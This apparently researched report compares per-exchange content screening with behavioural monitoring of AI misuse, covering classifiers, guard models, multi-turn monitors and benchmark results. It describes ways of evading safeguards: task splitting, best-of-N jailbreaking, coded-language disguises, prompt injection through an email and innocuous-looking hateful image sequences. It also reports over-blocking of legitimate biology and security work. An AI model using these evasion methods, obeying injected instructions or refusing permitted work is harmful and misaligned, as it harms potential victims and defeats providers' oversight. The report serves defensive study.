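# Monitoring the content of single AI conversations compared with monitoring behaviour over time

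## What a monitor can see: exchanges, conversations and accounts

Misuse monitoring means finding people who use an AI model to do harm. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft run large language models for the public and for other businesses, and they forbid uses such as fraud, malware and the sexual exploitation of children. They train their models to refuse such requests, but this training is brittle, as Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi point out in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), and users have many ways around it. Providers therefore also use monitors, separate systems that check the traffic between users and the model. When a monitor finds something suspect, it raises a flag to signal that the case needs action or review.

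Content monitoring examines the words and images in a single conversation, or in one prompt and its answer, without considering the customer's other activity. Behavioural monitoring looks for patterns in how an account, or a group of accounts, is used across conversations. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI all do both.

### From one exchange to a group of accounts

The basic unit is the exchange, meaning one prompt and the model's answer to it. Some monitors work on smaller pieces. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) presents one that reads the model's internal activity at every token, which is a word or part of a word.

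A conversation, which many papers call a session, is a series of exchanges in which the model can see what came before. It matters as a unit for monitoring because of task splitting (papers call it decomposition), in which a user divides a harmful task into requests that each look harmless. Pramod and colleagues used a set of split tasks in which each harmful goal was divided into three to thirteen requests, with a median of seven. A monitor that follows the whole conversation has a chance of putting the requests back together. But a user can close one conversation and open another, and a monitor confined to single conversations can't see the earlier requests.

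An account covers everything a customer does under one login or access key, but it doesn't always correspond to one person. A business that builds an app on a provider's model may pass thousands of its own users' requests through one account. OpenAI warns developers in its guidance that some of their users will probably try to break its rules.

One person can also run many accounts, so investigators look at groups of them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a cluster of Korean-language accounts that the company banned for trying to develop malware. Many of the accounts were active during the same short periods, and each seemed to keep to a single job, such as converting a Chrome extension for Apple's Safari browser or setting up a private network on a Windows server. Viewed alone, such an account looks much like that of a developer with one project.

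### What a monitor reads, and how long a span it judges

Monitors differ in what they read and in how long a stretch of activity they judge at once. They can read the text of conversations or usage records, meaning data about use other than the text itself, such as times, volumes, costs, devices and payment details. The two differences are separate, so a monitor that judges behaviour over time can also read text.

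Pramod and colleagues make a similar separation in their formal description of a monitor. They specify its view (which part of the record it sees), its cadence (how often it runs) and its scoring function (how it turns what it sees into a suspicion score). They also distinguish stateful monitors, which keep information from earlier exchanges and use it to judge later ones. The scheme does not require a monitor with a long span to use any particular kind of data.

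Most behavioural monitors depend heavily on text. Microsoft's abuse monitoring for its Azure OpenAI service begins with classifiers, models that score text or images for how likely they are to be harmful. A second component then measures how often and how severely a customer's traffic triggers the classifiers. OpenAI describes a simpler arrangement for GPT-5. It sorts single requests into risk levels, warns an organisation that repeatedly reaches the high ones, and cuts off access if the requests continue, usually after seven days. OpenAI thus scores each request separately but bases warnings and cut-offs on the organisation's record.

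Anthropic analyses more of the text itself. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes a method in which a language model summarises each interaction and then summarises the summaries, usually for a single user. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) also mentions a signal that requires only usage records, a spike in an account's activity compared with typical use. But most of the methods it lists involve reading what people wrote.

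The two kinds of monitoring therefore differ mainly in the period they cover and the records they need. A monitor can score a single exchange and then discard it, but judging a month of use requires some record of that month, whether the full text, a summary or a tally of scores. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives best-of-N jailbreaking as an example of an attack that would go unnoticed without such a record. In this attack, someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, from September 2026, claims more generally that analysing each interaction separately and then discarding it is not sufficient, because sophisticated misuse can spread over several sessions and accounts.

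OpenAI took a similar position a month earlier in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Under zero data retention, the provider does not store a customer's prompts and answers, and OpenAI acknowledged that its existing checks for these customers cover each interaction separately. Both companies were explaining their data policies to business customers, many of whom did not want their text stored. Neither gave a figure for how much misuse monitoring over the longer span catches.

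### Forty hotel reviews

Suppose a user asks a model to write a short review of a two-night stay at a seaside hotel, saying that the room was clean, the staff were friendly and breakfast was a little crowded. There is nothing wrong with this, since people often want help wording a review of somewhere they have stayed. But if the same account makes forty such requests in a fortnight, all for the same hotel, and the guest is variously a retired couple, a salesman and a family with a toddler, the requests together amount to a fake-review business, even though each is no worse than the first.

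A classifier that scores each exchange gives forty scores close to zero, and adding them up over the account still produces no flags. Sumers and colleagues identify this weakness in monitors built on such scores, because reducing an interaction to a single number removes whatever linked it to the others. Their example is a request to click a button on a website, which could come from someone testing a page or from a click farm defrauding advertisers. A count taken from usage records would show the volume but could not distinguish forty reviews of one hotel from forty descriptions of products in a shop. The hotel's name stays the same while the guest keeps changing, which reveals the business, but a monitor has to keep some of the earlier content to detect this pattern.

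How much a monitor needs to see depends on how the user spreads out the work. If the user makes forty related requests in one conversation, a monitor that follows the whole conversation can find the pattern. If the user starts a new conversation for each request, the monitor has to cover the whole account. If the requests are split across forty accounts, with one request each, it has to examine the accounts as a group.

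In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a complaint against Rytr, an AI writing service with a feature for testimonials and reviews. One user typed little more than "dog shampoo" and received a review written as if by a delighted owner whose dog now smelled better and shed less. Any customer might have written that review, but the number of reviews some accounts generated was suspicious. According to the FTC's *In the Matter of Rytr LLC*, 24 subscribers had each generated more than 10,000. One had produced more than 83,000 for packing and moving services, and another more than 39,200 in a single month for "replica" designer handbags and watches.

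Rytr settled, but in December 2025 the commission, under new leadership, threw out the settlement. In its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the FTC objected that the complaint never alleged that anyone had published the reviews or that Rytr knew of any unlawful use. The commission was ruling on Rytr's legal liability and was also acting on a White House plan to remove burdens on AI companies, so its decision does not establish whether the reviews were fakes. Still, every provider faces the same gap in evidence, because it can see text leave its system but usually cannot see where the text goes. Ten thousand reviews from one subscriber are therefore strong grounds for a closer look, but not proof that the reviews are fakes.

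In its threat report of 7 October 2025, OpenAI describes a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating texts, modifying code or creating a website, that may be innocent or abusive depending on their context. To catch abuse there without disrupting ordinary users, its investigators wrote, they focus on "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions". Press coverage, including Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse*, repeated the sentence. The investigators were explaining how they pursue organised groups such as scam centres and malware developers. They did not mean that OpenAI ignores single exchanges. In the same report they note that its models refused outright malicious requests, and that a Russian-speaking malware developer asked instead for pieces of code that are not harmful in themselves. When a conversation or an account is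 flagged, trained OpenAI staff weigh the interaction itself, the surrounding conversation and any relevant behaviour over time.

### An account with no history

In the opposite case to the hotel example, someone opens an account and five minutes later makes a first request, for sexual material involving a child. A behavioural monitor can't detect a pattern from one request with no earlier conversations to compare it with, and a provider that waited for a pattern would allow more of the abuse before acting. A content monitor can flag the request on its own, because it breaks the rules no matter who sends it or how rarely.

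OpenAI (2025) blocks attempts to produce sexual content involving minors and reports any attempt to upload child abuse material. Anthropic compares hashes (short codes that act as fingerprints) of uploaded images against databases of known abuse images, so it can identify abuse material from a single picture. OpenAI also keeps images for manual review if its systems flag them as possible child abuse material, even for customers who have been promised zero data retention.

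However, outside information can sometimes tie even a new account to abuse. In one phishing case that OpenAI investigated, the email address behind a ChatGPT account had reportedly also sent phishing messages. Such a link can make an account suspicious before it has done much, but only if someone outside has already noticed the address.

### Blocking during an exchange and finding misuse afterwards

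A provider can intervene while the model is answering or afterwards. Microsoft runs its content filters as the answer is produced, so it can block harmful text before it reaches the user. Its abuse monitoring looks for recurring content or behaviour and may then select a sample of the customer's prompts and answers for automated review, followed by human review where necessary. Anthropic can also steer an answer in progress by adding instructions for the model, or stop it altogether. After investigating a pattern of violations, it may warn the customer or close the account.

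How much late detection matters depends on the harm. Closing the reviewer's account after the fortieth review prevents further reviews, and the hotel site can still remove the first forty, but stolen data can't be taken back. Pramod and colleagues give the example of an AI agent, a model that acts through tools such as email. At message 14 the agent drafts an email designed to trick people out of their passwords, and at message 25 it commits to sending it. It then collects the passwords, logs in, and at message 68 mails the stolen data to the attacker. They credit a monitor only if its first flag falls between messages 25 and 68, because a flag at message 1 would interrupt an agent that had done nothing wrong yet, and a flag at message 71 would come after the theft.

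A monitor that uses earlier requests can still block a live one. OpenAI's check on GPT-5, for example, returns an error to a live request because of what the organisation sent earlier. But a monitor can detect a pattern only once the pattern exists, and by then the model will normally have answered the first requests in it. Alfano and colleagues argue that having a second language model check every step of an agent's work is often too slow and expensive to be practical. Their small probe, running on one additional graphics processor, reduced the system's output by only 0.6% with 64 users at once.

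### Measuring a monitor's mistakes

Suppose a provider has 10,000 accounts, of which 100 are harmful, and a monitor flags 278 of them. These counts are invented.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful accounts | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless accounts | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 278 | 9,722 | 10,000 |

The base rate is how common harmful cases are in the traffic: 100 out of 10,000, or 1%. Recall is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, 198 out of 9,900, or 2%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, 80 out of 278, or about 29%. About seven in ten flags are wrong, even though the monitor catches most harmful cases and flags few harmless ones, because harmless cases far outnumber harmful ones.

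Most monitors produce a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which a case is flagged. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate. To compare monitors without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUC, which is the probability that a monitor scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The counts in the table are not enough to calculate an AUC because they record only whether each account scored above or below one threshold.

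Researchers also commonly fix the false positive rate and report recall. Alfano and colleagues set their probe to flag at most 5% of harmless records, and it detected 93.1% of harmful material, compared with 72.7% for a monitor that used a language model to read the text. Pramod and colleagues report recall with a false positive limit of 10%. They avoid measures that shift with the base rate, because misuse is rare in real traffic but common in the benchmarks researchers build to study it. In their main set of split tasks, for example, half of the traces are harmful.

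None of these figures measures whether a flag came in time. The best monitors that Pramod and colleagues tested reached an AUC of 0.95 on split tasks, but every monitor did poorly at raising its first flag within the period when it could help.

A monitor's false-alarm rate depends on the unit being counted. Alfano and colleagues counted detections by chunks of an agent's work but set their limit on false alarms by whole traces, the full records of a task, and these units are not interchangeable. If a monitor wrongly flags 2% of harmless exchanges, and its errors are independent, an innocent account with forty exchanges has about a 55% chance (1 − 0.98⁴⁰) of at least one false flag. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because a nurse who asks about overdoses is likely to ask again. False flags therefore tend to fall on fewer accounts than this calculation suggests, and on those accounts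 they can look like a pattern of misuse.

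## Screening a single prompt and its answer

A provider that screens single exchanges puts each one through a short series of checks. If the prompt comes with an image, software compares the image with a database of known child abuse material. A classifier scores the prompt, and the same or another classifier scores the answer as the model writes it. When a score crosses the threshold, the system can block the exchange, pass the request to a less capable model, or send the exchange to a stronger classifier for a second check. Otherwise the user gets the answer without noticing the checks.

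### Matching known images

In hash matching, software looks up an image's hash, or digital fingerprint, in a list of hashes from images that people have already confirmed as abuse. The method involves no judgement about what the picture shows. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) says its list comes from the company's own child safety team and a library vetted by Thorn, a non-profit that builds child-protection technology. OpenAI reports every upload of or request for child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house for these reports, and bans the account at once. If the user came through another company's app, OpenAI tells the developer, and bans the developer too if they don't remove the user.

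Lists of known abuse images don't include newly made ones. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks abuse material, reported more than 8,000 AI-generated items in the first half of 2025, up 14% on the previous year, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI releases Child Safety Blueprint to fight AI enabled abuse* (2026). OpenAI therefore also runs uploads through a Thorn classifier that estimates whether an unfamiliar image shows abuse. Some users upload abuse images and ask only for a detailed description, while others work the images into a fictional role-play. Checking the image catches both, regardless of the accompanying text.

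The classifier's performance is hard to establish. US law forbids anyone to possess or create such material, and OpenAI notes that this rules out testing its models even with simulated examples. OpenAI's account includes no detection rate.

### From a written policy to a score

Harmful text seldom repeats word for word, so a lookup list is of little use and a classifier has to generalise from examples. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the traditional method, in which people label thousands of examples as safe or unsafe under a written policy and the classifier learns to tell the two groups apart. The classifier never receives the policy itself, so the distinction it learns may differ from the one the policy's writers intended. It also has to be retrained whenever the policy changes.

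Anthropic automated much of this work. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started with a "constitution", a written list of the kinds of content to forbid and allow. They used it to generate synthetic prompts and answers, then trained classifiers on these and a large stock of harmless text. To change the policy, developers rewrite the constitution, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers.

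Harmless training examples need as much care as harmful ones. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes an attempt to reduce a classifier's false positives by relabelling 19,033 borderline answers as safe. The false positive rate halved, but recall fell by 17 percentage points because the classifier had begun to treat whole topics as safe. The researchers then paired every safe answer with an unsafe reply to the same prompt, similar in vocabulary and length, so that only the harmful detail separated the two.

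Some newer classifiers read the policy each time they check content. A developer gives gpt-oss-safeguard a policy and a piece of content, and the model reasons before giving a verdict, so a new rule takes effect as soon as someone writes it. This is slow and takes a lot of computing power. In some launches, OpenAI has devoted as much as 16% of total computing power to such safety reasoning, and it found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) reports that reasoning can also raise a safety classifier's overall accuracy while lowering its recall at the operating points that matter most.

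Whatever the training method, the classifier has to produce a number. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, present a classifier that takes a question, such as "Does this content promote violence?", along with the text or image to judge. The model gives a raw score *y* to the answer "yes" and *n* to the answer "no", and the safety score is

s = e^y / (e^y + e^n)

which always lies between 0 and 1. If "yes" scores two points higher than "no", *s* is about 0.88. That is above Shieldstral's threshold of 0.5, so it flags the content, but an operator who had set the threshold at 0.9 would let the same content through.

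Developers often set a classifier's thresholds by first deciding how many refusals they are willing to accept. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) adjusted several of their thresholds until the classifier refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. They then measured how many attacks it stopped at that setting.

### Why the answer needs checking too

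A harmless-looking prompt can lead to a harmful answer. In an example from Lenin and colleagues, a user asks about the toxicity of a pesticide, and after several paragraphs the answer moves on to how to make it. The user may also have found a jailbreak that the prompt check doesn't recognise, or the model may have followed instructions hidden in a web page. The answer can also show that a suspicious prompt was harmless. If someone asks about chemical attacks in the First World War and gets a historical account, there is no reason to block it.

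Users usually see an answer appear while the model is still writing it, so the check has to work on unfinished text. At each token, HaloGuard estimates the probability that the answer so far is unsafe. It stops the answer if that probability reaches 0.975 at one token or 0.70 at two tokens in a row. The higher threshold prevents a single mistaken score from cutting off a good answer, and the lower one catches answers that become unsafe more gradually. Anything the model wrote before the stop has already reached the user. For the most severe harms, Lenin and colleagues advise operators to hold back a short stretch of text before displaying it.

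A classifier that receives the answer may still judge by the prompt. The same researchers tested this with 332 pairs of answers. Both answers in a pair replied to the same prompt, but one was safe throughout and the other turned harmful midway. An early version of HaloGuard stopped only the harmful answer in 13.9% of pairs, both answers in 45.8%, neither in 40.4%, and never only the safe one. It usually treated the two answers alike, which suggests that it was responding to the prompt. About 98% of the unsafe answers in its training data were harmful from the first token, so it could do well without learning where an answer turns harmful. Retraining on paired answers helped, though the released version keeps only part of that gain in exchange for better scores on standard tests.

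### Constitutional Classifiers++

Some answers make sense only alongside the prompt. Anthropic's earlier system used one classifier for prompts and another that judged answers without the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could scatter a forbidden request through a long harmless text, or have the model answer in coded language that only the prompt explained. These disguises also reduced the model's performance. Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one disguise and 49% with another. The gap between the two results worried the researchers because it suggested that attackers could find disguises that reduce performance less.

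Anthropic's remedy was an exchange classifier. It checks the prompt, then checks the answer together with the prompt, in batches of tokens, as the model writes. To compare it with the earlier system, Anthropic had testers look for universal jailbreaks, methods that defeat the safeguards on most of the forbidden questions in a field. The testers had eight target questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got more than five of them answered in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Testers found 13 such attacks in 695,000 attempts on the earlier system and 2 in 226,000 attempts on the exchange classifier. The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run.

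To save compute, the researchers put a lighter classifier in front of the exchange classifier. A false alarm from the lighter classifier only leads to a second check, so its threshold can be low. In their first version, it passed on about 10% of traffic. Together with newer models and more efficient software, this design reduced compute by a factor of 5.4 compared with the exchange classifier alone.

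The final version replaces the lightweight classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the model's internal activity, similar in principle to the one Alfano and colleagues built for cyber misuse. The model produces that activity anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that on an open model with 27 billion parameters, a probe would need about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. When the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's raw score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. In tests on recorded attacks, a combination of this kind outperformed either part alone because the two tend to make different mistakes.

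Anthropic ran the system in the background on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic throughout December 2025. For every 100,000 exchanges, the probe escalated about 5,500 to the larger classifier, which cleared more than 99% of them and flagged about 50 for refusal. Some of those 50 may have been correct refusals, so false alarms made up at most 0.05% of traffic.

| System | Computing cost relative to the earlier system | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
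|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system: separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5% | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is the clearest result. How much refusals improved depends on the baseline. The researchers compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported in 2025, but when the researchers measured the earlier design themselves, its rate was only 0.073%. The final system also refuses slightly more than the two versions before it.

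The evidence on robustness is promising but limited. In about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, testers found one high-risk vulnerability in the final system. None of them got all eight questions answered at the required level of detail. At the earlier system's rate, that many attempts would have produced three or four vulnerabilities, so chance could explain some of the difference. Expert testers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the version with two classifiers, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

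OpenAI also screens in stages. For biology and self-harm, small, fast classifiers pick out content on the topic, and a reasoning model then reviews it. These classifiers only have to recognise the subject, whereas Anthropic's probe looks for attempts to extract forbidden material.

### Open guard models

A business that can't build its own classifiers can download a guard model, a ready-made classifier for prompts, answers or both. Later guard models followed the design of Llama Guard, which Meta released in 2023. *ExpGuard* (2026) reports that Llama Guard missed an average of 40.5% of harmful prompts and 58.2% of harmful answers on public test sets.

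Current guards do much better. HaloGuard 2.0, released in November 2026, has 0.8 billion parameters, which makes it small enough to run alongside a much larger model. Across six English test sets containing 12,347 answers, Lenin and colleagues report a recall of 80.5%, a precision of 84.1% and a false positive rate of 14.3%. Its average F1, which combines precision and recall, is 83.6. Two of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard models, five and ten times its size, score almost exactly the same.

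The average covers a wide range of results. HaloGuard caught 93% of the harmful answers on HarmBench, which consists of plainly harmful requests, and raised no false alarms. On WildGuardTest, which includes disguised requests, it missed 30.1% of the harmful answers. Its companion model for prompts has an F1 of 95.9 on WildGuardTest, compared with 71.9 for HaloGuard 2.0 on answers. It is evidently easier to recognise a suspicious prompt than to tell whether the answer is harmful.

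These scores may be slightly too high, because HaloGuard's developers used errors on the same test sets to plan its corrective training. They also chose its thresholds on those sets, although the average F1 fell only to 83.3 in a check on held-back halves. The developers also found wrong labels in the test sets, which explained 19.4% of the 3,107 apparent errors they reviewed from an intermediate version.

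A false positive rate of 14.3% would be too high for a public chatbot, but test sets contain far more borderline material than ordinary traffic does. *PGuard* (2026) reports that, on harmless real-world text, versions of another guard blocked between 3.69% and 5.05% of prompts and between 2.32% and 2.80% of answers. These rates are still many times that of Anthropic's system, which covers only one narrow group of weapons. A general guard checks for more kinds of harm, so it has more chances to flag harmless text by mistake.

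### Harms that one exchange is enough to show

This kind of screening works best when the text or image contains all the evidence needed. A known child abuse image is the clearest case. Someone who asks for complete instructions for making a nerve agent may conceivably have a good reason, but the danger is so great that a provider can refuse everyone.

Similarly, if a user asks for a message telling a former girlfriend that her house will burn down with her inside, the request contains both the target and the threat. Evidence of graphic material may appear only in the answer, since the prompt can be as bland as an instruction to continue the scene. OpenAI checks the output of its image generation and its video generator, Sora 2, step by step and blocks unsafe material before it is complete.

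### Dual-use questions and harmless wording

The hardest requests to screen are dual-use, meaning that the same information can be used for good or harm. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from toxic components of snake venom. A vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack could type the same question, and no classifier could tell from the wording which of them had asked it.

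When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable model (Anthropic, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, describes work sessions that stopped halfway. With advice from outside experts, Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's constitution to set out the benign uses in detail, and then retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the number of biology requests going to the weaker model fell by about 85%.

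The new classifier lets through far more questions about symptoms and laboratory results. Anthropic writes that the classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research content, but gives no figure for how much it misses. As a safety margin, the classifier also blocks some questions that are very probably innocent. In August 2026 Fable 5 was still diverting requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, which made it unusable for professional drug research. For these customers, Anthropic has a verification programme that gives life scientists looser safeguards. The programme relies on knowing who the customer is, which the text of an exchange can't establish.

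Computer security has the same problem, since people must find a flaw before they can fix or exploit it. Security researchers complained that routine code analysis set off Fable 5's filters, according to *Les chercheurs en cybersécurité sont mécontents des mesures de sécurité*, an article on the French site Developpez. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some users could expect roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session with Fable 5.1 in September.

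Other requests pass because nothing in them looks sensitive. For example, a user might ask for a friendly text message that says, "Hi Mum, I've dropped my phone in the sink, this is my new number." The message could be true, but scammers commonly send the same thing and ask for money a few messages later. A classifier strict enough to block the request would also block many honest users. The single hotel review in the previous section passes for the same reason, and so does each piece of a harmful task that a user has split up.

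A classifier also misses whatever its policy leaves out. Constitutional Classifiers++ covers weapons of mass destruction but not fraud, and Anthropic runs other classifiers alongside it for other harms. HaloGuard's constitution treats an insulting answer as safe unless it also gives harmful help, whereas many other guards would flag the insult. Calvi and colleagues object to fixed lists of categories because content that suits a security research tool could do serious damage on a mental health service. Shieldstral lets operators write their own questions, though they still have to think of a harm before they can ask about it. It reached an F1 of 91.3% on categories that its developers had designed separately from its training categories.

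### Fiction, news and moderation work

Many false alarms come from harmless text that uses the same words as harmful text. XSTest, a set of safe prompts that sound dangerous, includes a question about how not to "bomb" a school test. A guard called LR-Guard wrongly flagged 4% of its safe prompts, according to *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026). Lenin and colleagues found that their early version reacted to "kill the lights" and to "shoot" meaning to take photographs.

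Fiction is harder to screen because its dangerous words may mean exactly what they appear to mean. A thriller needs a villain who makes credible threats, and a classifier that judges by wording will flag them. But a provider can't exempt everything labelled as fiction. OpenAI has caught users trying to obtain sexual material about children by asking for fiction, and it bans them because the story itself is the forbidden content. A chemical recipe also works just as well when a character in a novel reads it aloud. It is therefore more useful to judge fiction by what the answer contains, which can allow a murder scene but not a working recipe.

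Text can describe bombings and killings without being offensive, as news reports do. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) gives examples of models flagging inoffensive text for its event-related wording, even under a rule that allowed brief or incidental mentions of sensitive subjects. Blocklists, which remove text containing listed words, are cruder and do worse. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that they suppressed non-pornographic writing by sex educators and gay people.

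Content moderators constantly face this problem because they handle other people's abuse. A moderator might paste in forty threatening comments and ask which of them break the site's rules. The prompt is full of threats, and a classifier with HaloGuard's early fault would block the reply too, even though it only sorts the comments into two lists. A rule based on the user's purpose would allow the moderator's request. But the only evidence of that purpose is what the user says, and someone who wants help improving the threats can also claim to be a moderator.

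## Following one conversation from start to finish

Earlier messages can change what a request means. Suppose the person who pasted in forty threatening comments now writes, "Make number twelve more frightening." On its own, that message could refer to a list of ghost stories. A monitor can tell that number twelve is a threat, and that the user probably isn't a moderator, only if it has the earlier prompt.

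### Rereading the conversation as it grows

A monitor that follows a conversation usually rereads it from the beginning each time someone adds a message. Pramod and colleagues built three basic monitors that differ in what they read, when they run and what they judge. Each uses a language model that reasons briefly and then gives a score from 1 (harmless) to 10 (clearly malicious).

- The single-message monitor reads only the agent's latest message and rates the action in it.
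- The intent monitor reads everything so far whenever the user, the agent or a tool adds a message. It rates how malicious the tasks are when taken together.
- The action monitor also reads everything so far, but it runs only after the agent's messages and rates only the agent's latest action.

None of them examines the account's other conversations, so the action monitor is not a behavioural monitor, even though it evaluates what the agent does.

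When a score reaches the threshold, the monitor ends the conversation. If *s*ₜ is the score after message *t* and θ is the threshold, the first flag comes at

t* = min{t : sₜ ≥ θ}

and later scores make no difference. OpenAI's *Guardrails Evaluation Tool*, software for testing monitors on recorded conversations, can go through a recording turn by turn or analyse all of it in one pass. A single pass can establish that a conversation was harmful, but not how early a monitor would have stopped it.

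Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, define the harm that calls for this kind of monitor. Let *g* be the score of a turn judged alone, with threshold τ, and *G* its score given the history, with threshold θ. A conversation qualifies if it breaks the rules as a whole and

max g < τ, but max G ≥ θ.

Task splitting fits this definition, as do rewording a request until the model stops refusing and collecting harmless facts about someone until together they identify the person. Which conversations fit depends on the classifier behind *g*, since a better one would catch some of them from a single turn.

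### Hateful stories made of ordinary pictures

In a Nazi children's book of 1936, one picture shows a prosperous couple consulting a thin Jewish lawyer. In the next, the couple are poor and the lawyer is fat and rich. Each picture is fairly ordinary on its own, but together they make an antisemitic accusation. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (Leng, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether image generators would produce stories of this kind. The researchers turned 55 hateful or otherwise harmful stories from the forum 4chan into sequences of two to five ordinary-looking prompts, and ran them on five models from Google and OpenAI. Refusals and errors stopped only 2.2% to 6.2% of the attempts, depending on the model. Human annotators judged 80.4% to 99.0% of the finished stories hateful.

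The researchers then added a language model to monitor the prompts. Before each new picture, it reread all the prompts so far and ended the session if they were hateful when taken together. It stopped 107 of 110 hateful sequences and 2 of 110 harmless ones. The harmless sequences had the same settings and similar characters, so the monitor could not succeed by reacting to the subject alone. When the same model judged only the finished pictures, it caught at most 67.5% of hateful stories, or 80.2% when it first described the pictures. In this test, the user's prompts were better evidence than the pictures, although no session was long enough to hide the pattern among unrelated requests.

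Monitors generally have more evidence as a conversation continues. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) reports that harmful and harmless conversations are hard to tell apart from a model's internal activity in the early turns, and much easier in the middle and late ones. Removing the conversation history generally made them harder to tell apart. But waiting for stronger evidence gives the model time to complete more of a harmful task.

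### The forerunner

Chen, Joshi and colleagues addressed task splitting in *Monitoring decomposition attacks in LLMs with lightweight sequential monitors* (2025). As Pramod and colleagues describe it, the monitor reads the user's prompts so far, estimates the probability that the user has a harmful goal, and halts the conversation once that probability crosses a threshold. Chen, Joshi and colleagues tested ten models as the monitor. A small model given worked examples, or told to reason step by step, did better than dedicated reasoning models at a fraction of the cost. They also found that mixing unrelated harmless requests into a split task made it harder to recognise.

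Their test gave a monitor credit for any flag up to the request that made the harmful goal achievable. A monitor that flagged the first request of a harmful conversation therefore received full marks, even if that request was an ordinary web search. The test data contained only the user's prompts, not the agent's replies or actions.

### The Oxford benchmark

Pramod and colleagues at Oxford added the agent's side of the conversation and a second threat, prompt injection, in which the harmful instruction comes from a tool. For example, someone might ask an agent to summarise her inbox, and one of the emails might contain an instruction to forward her bank statements to a stranger. If the agent obeys, the user is the victim. A monitor should stop the agent, but its flag is no reason to suspect her account.

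The benchmark has about 6,200 transcripts:

- 1,165 contain either a split harmful task (582) or an ordinary task with several steps (583).
- 582 contain the same harmful tasks with harmless requests mixed in.
- 1,644 copy a harmful transcript up to some point, where the agent refuses to go on.
- 2,828 contain an injected instruction, which the agent obeys in 1,881 cases and ignores in 947.

The split tasks come from Chen and colleagues' data, and the injected instructions come from AgentDojo, a test of agents. Gemma 4, an open model from Google, wrote the rest, including the tool results, so no real system was involved.

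To judge timing, the researchers marked a harm window in each harmful transcript. The window opens when the agent first commits to an action that is harmful in itself, and closes when the agent carries out the final goal. In the earlier phishing example, it runs from message 25 to message 68. The draft at message 14 falls outside the window because a draft has not yet hurt anyone. The agent takes more harmful steps at messages 32, 41 to 44 and 51, and commits to the attacker's final goal at message 67. This window is unusually long at 44 messages. The median is ten messages for split tasks and two for injected instructions.

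The timing score is the share of harmful transcripts in which the first flag falls inside the window. A monitor should maximise P(t* ∈ W | harmful), where t* is the point of the first flag and *W* is the window, while flagging no more than 10% of harmless transcripts.

### Judging the agent's actions

The researchers tested 17 configurations, 14 of them prompted language models and three based on ready-made guard models. The table gives the main results with Gemma 4 as the monitor. The extract-and-evaluate monitor calls the model twice, first to pick out suspicious quotations from the conversation and then to score the agent from those quotations and the user's first message.

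| Monitor | Split tasks: AUC | Recall | Timing score | Injected instructions: AUC | Recall | Timing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-message | 0.904 | 78.4% | 33.4% | 0.921 | 81.5% | 62.4% |
| Intent | 0.960 | 95.6% | 16.6% | 0.521 | – | – |
| Action | 0.952 | 94.3% | 43.3% | 0.985 | 99.7% | 94.9% |
| Extract-and-evaluate | 0.953 | 93.2% | 49.5% | 0.990 | 99.5% | 90.0% |

On split tasks, the single-message monitor already does well. The user's requests may look harmless, but the agent's actions often do not. Reading the whole conversation raises the AUC by about 0.05, whether the monitor judges intent or action.

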